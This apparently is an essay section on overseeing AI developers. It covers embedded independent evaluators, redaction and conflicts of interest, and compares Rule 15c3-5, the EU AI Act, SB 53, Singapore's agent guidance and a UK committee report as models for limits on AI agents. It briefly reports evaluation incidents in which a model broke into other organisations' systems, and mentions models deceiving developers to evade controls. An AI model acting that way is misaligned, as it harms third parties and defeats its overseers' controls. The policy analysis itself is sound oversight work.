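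| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this much. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment, which seems right given who the findings are for.

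Six people working for four months, as in Apollo's project, can still find a good deal, but one of the project's terms particularly limits them. If an employee tells Apollo that engineers often switch a monitor off, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what the public learns from its employees. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

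### How much a redaction can remove

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed narrow grounds for redaction. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

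These grounds are narrow, but they can still cover a lot of material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which ones rested on redacted evidence.

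That right to describe the gaps is valuable because a reader who knows that the best evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less, or only as far as they trust METR. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Much of the difference is probably due to the reports' subjects, since the speed of a company's research is a trade secret in a way that a gap in its monitoring isn't.

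Delaying publication is another restriction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw like the one in Anthropic's labelling, which an agent or an attacker could exploit. But the agreement should set a final date, or a company could keep postponing publication by leaving the repair unfinished.

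### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Assessors have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a twelve-organisation network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, and the standard's full title refers to "minimum operating conditions". Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

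The forum followed this with an open letter in September 2026, after several chief executives had backed embedded evaluators. More than 200 people have signed it, by Transluce's count, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its backers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes these conditions:

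1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
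3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and the company helps them to be.

DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), a machine-written summary in Chinese, adds requirements for the same access as employees, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish and legal protection against retaliation. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI meets some of these requirements. Transluce can take concerns straight to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted findings. But OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides what else they may see.

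The forum's critics think its rules are too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces ties between the forum's members, the AI industry and the charities that fund much AI safety work. In Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the criticism turns to gaps in AEF-1:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
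- It requires assessors to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one.
- It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It doesn't deal with the hope of future access.
- Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

A few more lines of text could close the gaps about jobs and donors. The problem of future access is harder to fix, because assessors who want to come back have a reason to soften their findings even if nobody has offered them anything. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would help. So would using several assessors, since any who softened their findings would risk being contradicted by the others. Banning everyone with past ties to the industry would go too far. Charnock and colleagues point out that few people have the expertise, and they prefer disclosing and managing conflicts of interest to excluding everyone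 who has one.

### Two favourable reports

The White House accord calls for outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for *Fortune*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and stricter rules on qualifications could bring it customers.

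The objection can be tested without relying on Desai's motives. Two hypothetical developers each run agents on ten internal systems. Each has monitoring gaps on either none or three of those systems, and an outsider thinks both possibilities are equally likely. Each buys an assessment and receives a report that found no gaps.

The first developer chose a system it knew to be sound for the assessor to test. The report would have been favourable whether or not the other nine systems had gaps, so the outsider has learned nothing about them, and the chance of gaps is still 50%.

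The second developer let the assessor pick five systems at random and test them thoroughly. If there were three gaps, the assessor would miss them only if all three lay in the five untested systems. The probability of that is

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12

so a favourable report reduces the chance of gaps from 50% to 1 in 13, or about 8%.

Desai is right that the accord's wording doesn't distinguish between these reports, but rules on qualifications wouldn't either. The first assessor may have been brilliant, unpaid and accredited, and may have written nothing untrue. The reports differ in who chose the questions, and a reader can see this only if the report states its scope, which Desai also asks for. Requiring a statement of scope gives Schellman no particular advantage over its rivals, whereas requiring accreditation might.

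A wide scope isn't enough by itself, and testing half the systems properly is much more informative than reading about all of them. Suppose the second assessor had covered all ten systems, but only by reading the developer's own documents, and had a one in five chance of noticing each gap. It would miss all three gaps about 51% of the time (0.8³), and a favourable report would leave a 34% chance of gaps.

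The assessor's freedom to publish also affects the figures. If the second developer could suppress a bad report and hire another assessor, four attempts would give it about a 29% chance of at least one favourable report despite the gaps. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn that it had been assessed. They acknowledge that the clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part. It would also make every favourable report from such a company less convincing, unless the company disclosed how many assessments it had commissioned.

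### Bank examiners and the loss of distance

An assessor who spends months in the same office learns things that a visitor wouldn't, but daily contact with the people being assessed may reduce their detachment, even if they have all four freedoms. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The OCC, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

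Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

I think the last point is the most serious. A bank can't remove its examiners, so even one with friends there can write a harsh report and keep working on site. METR's staff could lose their access to a developer after writing such a report. The developer could reduce this worry by granting access for a fixed term and promising to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

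Other remedies come from banking and auditing, and each has a drawback. Rotating assessors limits the friendships they form on site but loses what they have learned about the systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, but a similar rule would make assessors harder to recruit. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the assessors' off-site colleagues review the findings.

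That review preserves more knowledge than the alternatives. Closeness does little harm to a finding such as the labelling flaw, because somebody else can check it by changing the setting and seeing what happens. It is more dangerous when the assessor has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether an explanation is good enough. The embedded staff could therefore gather the evidence and leave those judgements to colleagues who have never worked there.

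### What a board committee should ask

A board committee usually gets a report after the scope, access and fee have been settled, when it is too late to change them. It can still find out how much the report is worth by asking the assessor, with no managers in the room:

1. Who chose what you tested, and what share of our agents and systems did that cover? If the product team chose, the committee should assume nothing about the rest.
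2. What did you ask to see and not get? Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and a committee should expect the same list.
3. Which conclusions rest on your own tests, and which on our documents or on what employees told you?
4. What did the company remove from the public version, and may we read the full one?
5. What have you, your employer and your main donors received from us or our competitors, and what do you hope to receive? This includes jobs, shares and future access.
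6. Did anyone on your team help to design the controls you tested?
7. Has the company stopped or delayed any other assessment this year? The committee should put this one to management as well, since the assessor may not know.
8. Which changes to the model, its tools or its monitoring would make your findings out of date?

The committee then has to make sure somebody acts on the answers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone can't change a company's behaviour, and that companies also need clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find. For each serious finding, the committee should name one manager to fix it and a date to fix it by, and ask the assessor to repeat the failed test.

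## What laws and official guidance require

A company that fixes the problems its assessors find can still drop all its safeguards the next year unless a law requires it to keep them. Laws on AI are new and regulators have enforced few of them, so an older law is a useful starting point. Since 2011, US stockbrokers have had to put automatic limits on their trading, and their chief executives have had to certify those limits every year.

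### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

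1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg afterwards.
2. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
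3. From 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. The eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code. Without a working counter, it went on trading after it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
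5. Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned.

One of Knight's existing limits could have prevented most of this. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $148 million a minute, so the account passed its limit in under a second. Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

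Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Rule 15c3-5

Knight was already breaking the law before the market opened that day. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), it has four main requirements:

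- **Limits before the trade.** The broker's controls must reject any order that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.
- **Control.** These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".
- **Review.** At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, following a written procedure, and keep a record of the review.
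- **Certification.** Every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds, which must be "appropriate". According to the National Law Review, the SEC's staff allow brokers to use another company's software for the checks if the broker keeps exclusive control and does not simply take the supplier's word that the software works.

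Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule (SEC, 2013). It paid $12 million, under 3% of its trading losses. It also had to hire an independent consultant, on terms that address several of the problems with paid assessors. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without approval from SEC staff, the consultant had to send each report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, and Knight could not offer the consultant other work for two years afterwards. If Knight and the consultant could not agree on a recommendation, Knight had to accept it.

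The certification was the weakest part. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice this drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar one. Better wording would hardly have helped, because the review behind the certification was poor. Compliance staff had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned.

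### What would carry over to AI agents

Most of the rule could apply outside share trading. An online shop's payment system can reject an excessive refund just as a broker's software rejects an excessive order, and the check works regardless of how the agent arrived at the amount. Letting each company choose its own thresholds also makes sense for agents, since legislators could not set one figure that suits both a refund agent and a hospital scheduler.

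Exclusive control matters more for agents than for brokers because the deployer often rents both the model and the harness. Under an equivalent rule, the shop could use its supplier's software to cap refunds, but the supplier couldn't raise the cap. The rule does not specify who inside the firm should hold that control, so the product team could still edit its own limits.

An annual review is too infrequent for an agent whose model may change several times a year. A better rule for agents would require a review after every change of model, tools or permissions, and at least once a year.

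The rule's first requirement depends on trades being easy to count. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can calculate the whole firm's exposure. All orders leave through a few connections to the exchanges, where the broker can check them. The broker can also compare the orders leaving its router with what customers asked for, a control the SEC said Knight lacked.

Refunds share these features, but much of what agents do doesn't. A coding agent has no total exposure in dollars. A company could usefully cap the number of files the agent deletes or customer records it reads, but one deleted file may matter more than 10,000 others. A message that reveals a customer's address has no unusual size or price. Brokers can also sell shares they bought by mistake, at a loss, whereas nobody can take back leaked data. A version of Rule 15c3-5 for agents would therefore work well for payments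 and deletions, but poorly for anything an agent writes.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I) or systems used for listed purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). The Act calls the developer of such a system its "provider".

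Refunds are not on the list, so the Act does not require the shop to set a daily budget for its refund agent. If the shop also bought an agent to rank job applicants, a use that is on the list, three articles would matter most.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design where technically feasible. It must then test the product against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. This comes close to requiring a failure envelope, with a measured failure rate and a maximum acceptable rate. But the provider sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

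Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a "safe state". They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Under Article 26, the shop, as the deployer, would have to use the agent according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would have to monitor the agent and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. If the agent presented a risk, the shop would have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using the agent at work, the shop would also have to inform the affected employees and their representatives.

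A stop button suits a system that ranks applicants, because the shop can redo the ranking later. It does little against harm that happens quickly. Knight's staff were watching as the firm's losses grew, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Article 9's duty to reduce risk through design could lead a provider to build in hard limits, which apply regardless of the model's output, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them, whereas the trading rule does.

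Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk task becomes its provider, even if it didn't intend to. For example, a shop that asks its AI office assistant to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 9, although it can't retrain or inspect the model.

Breaches of these duties can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

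### The dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from | Delay |
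|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed purposes, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The EU's reason was that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Without standards, a provider knows it must manage risk but not what evidence will satisfy an inspector.

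A provider that lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling more units of that system without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. The amendment's explanation of this rule does not mention updates to an underlying AI model, though few changes to an agent would be bigger. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, even when a newer AI model would be safer.

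The amendments also weakened one duty that covers every AI system, including the refund agent. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. It now requires "measures to support" this understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. A training video would probably be enough, even if the night supervisor still didn't know when to press the button. The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

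Supervision is split when the developer and deployer are different companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. A separate company that deploys such a system remains under its national authority. If a large developer's agent harmed the shop's applicants, the AI Office would examine the agent's design and the national authority would examine how the shop used it.

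### Who answers for risk under the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these are already in force. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and it is more specific than the Act about who does what inside a company. It describes four responsibilities:

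- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, for instance the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it on to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research or products.
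- **Assurance** belongs to someone like a head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

This is the three lines model with a board above it. The ban on combining the third role with product work matters because it separates the person who measures a risk from the person who gains by taking it. Under the code, companies should also give each role enough money, staff and access to information. Smaller developers can use simpler arrangements.

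The board's committee has to oversee how the company manages risk, but the code does not give it a veto over each release. A developer could fill all four roles and still launch a model against the risk officer's advice, as long as it followed its own published procedure.

Under the 2026 amendments, codes like this one have "limited legal effect", and following one creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act. Ignoring the code is not itself illegal, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that ignores the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it if it doesn't.

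### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, lets companies choose their internal governance structure but requires them to publish it. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework has to describe:

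- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk
- the precautions for each threshold, and how the company reviews them before a release or extensive internal use
- how the company uses outside assessors
- its response to safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out
- how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight

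The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Employees must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and directors receive these reports every quarter.

SB 53 makes developers' voluntary promises legally binding. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework or makes a materially false statement about it. Developers can limit their exposure by promising very little, since a framework stating that "senior leaders review significant risks" would be hard to breach. Publication helps somewhat, because journalists and competitors can compare a vague framework with a better one.

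Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so that part of the definition would not have covered the evaluation incidents at Anthropic, in which a model broke into other organisations' systems but hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

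### Singapore's guidance for agents

The European and Californian laws concern AI systems and models in general. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance in four parts specifically for agents.

Under the first part, an organisation should assess and limit the risk before it deploys an agent. It should choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools and data to what those tasks require, and give each agent an identity so that its actions can be traced. Under the second part, the organisation should divide responsibility among developers, deployers, operators and users, and decide when a person must approve an action, particularly an irreversible one. It should also check whether that approval still works in practice.

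The third part covers technical controls, testing, gradual release and monitoring, and the fourth covers what users need to know about the agent and the training they need to work with it.

A shop that followed this guidance would write a specification much like the refund agent's, including its limited tools and its approval rule. The framework does not supply the figures, so the shop would still have to calculate its own worst loss. Singapore does not penalise organisations for ignoring the framework, but they remain legally responsible for what their agents do, and a court might ask why a company had disregarded well-known official advice.

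### The House of Commons report

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out what such a law would have to contain. It lists ten gaps, three of which directly concern limits and the authority to enforce them.

- **Containment.** Britain has too few controls on how developers train models and use them internally before release. The committee wants containment that the state can enforce.
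- **Independent verification.** Nobody outside the companies has to confirm their safety claims.
- **A power to stop.** The government lacks the power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that this arrangement doesn't guarantee that the institute sees a model before its release or hears about incidents. It also doesn't settle what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The signatories of the White House accord have promised outside audits, but it is also voluntary.

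A British power to stop would have limited reach. US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the committee acknowledges that these firms are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a model out of its hospitals and banks, but it could not halt a training run in California. It also could not control model weights once they are published, which is presumably why the committee lists irreversible release as a separate gap.

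The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A second parliamentary committee had reached a similar view in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. This is persuasive for faults in a model but less so for permissions, since only the shop can decide whether its agent needs access to every customer's orders. A fair law would have to divide liability according to who controlled the limit that failed.

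So far these are recommendations. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out principles for AI safety, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a model. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), noted in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that many of the principles were already in the report.

### Four questions for each text

The laws and guidance differ most clearly on whether limits must be written down, whether software must enforce them, who is accountable for them, and what happens after a breach.

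| Text | Written limits? | Enforced by software? | Named person or body? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 (brokers) | Yes, at levels the broker chooses | Yes, before each trade | Yes, the chief executive | Fines and orders from the SEC |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risks, tests and thresholds in writing | Not explicitly | Deployers assign competent people | Fines up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal, once the duties apply |
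| EU code of practice | Yes, in a safety framework | No | Yes, at board and executive level | None under the code, but fines under the Act |
| SB 53 | Yes, and published | No | The company describes its own governance | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Singapore's framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | No penalty of its own |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Wants thresholds for acceptable risk | Wants enforceable containment | Wants ministers to decide, accountable to Parliament | Wants a power to halt deployment |

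Only the trading rule firmly answers all four questions. The three European and Californian texts have strong provisions on documentation, and the code also has strong provisions on responsibility, but none of them clearly requires software that blocks an action. Singapore's framework recommends such controls for agents, but it is voluntary.

This is partly because trades are easy to count, so the SEC knew brokers could build the check it demanded. An agent's payments, deletions and uses of credentials are also easy to count. Legislators could require hard limits on those actions now and cover messages and advice with softer duties. Neither of the two binding AI texts, the EU AI Act and SB 53, makes this distinction.

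### Whether fixed duties age too quickly

The usual objection to requiring anything so definite is that the technology will outrun it. A government witness made the point in evidence to UK Parliament, suggesting that "static forms of regulation" may not suit what is coming, and the MPs behind the November report also want rules that are more flexible. Spelled out, the reasoning is this:

1. Legislators take years to agree on a duty, while agents change within months.
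2. A specific duty reflects the technology that its authors knew.
3. By the time it applies, it may demand something useless or overlook a new danger.
4. Detailed limits therefore belong in guidance, which officials can revise quickly, and not in law.

Recent history supports the first three steps. The EU had to amend its Act before the main high-risk duties took effect. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. California anticipated this and requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

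A law can require a process instead of setting a figure, so the fourth step doesn't follow. It can require every deployer to set limits, test them, name the person responsible for them, and repeat this whenever the model changes. That duty would have suited the agents of 2024 as well as those of 2026. Article 9 of the AI Act works this way, and so does Rule 15c3-5, which doesn't have to change when share prices rise.

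Knight shows how a process duty can fail. The firm had written procedures, periodic reviews and a signed certificate, but its staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. On the certificate, the SEC's order held that having processes is not the same as having reasonably designed controls. A company with only a process duty can produce extensive documentation and still have a limit, like Knight's $2 million one, that isn't connected to any control.

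Process duties can also be slow to take effect. Article 9 contains no figures that could go out of date, but the EU postponed it because the standards describing a good process for providers were unfinished.

The trading rule avoids the worst of this by combining a process with a result that an inspector can test. The broker sets the threshold, but its software must reject any order that exceeds it. An equivalent duty for the shop would let it set its own 200-euro cap and require the payment system to refuse a refund of 201 euros. An inspector could check this in a minute on a dummy account, without knowing which model the agent runs on.

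That test would not show whether 200 euros was a sensible cap. A careless company could set its limit at 2 million euros and enforce it perfectly. Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds, so the SEC can challenge one like that, but only because its staff know enough about trading to recognise it. A regulator of agents would need staff who can read and dispute a worst-loss calculation, and the power to see it before something goes wrong.
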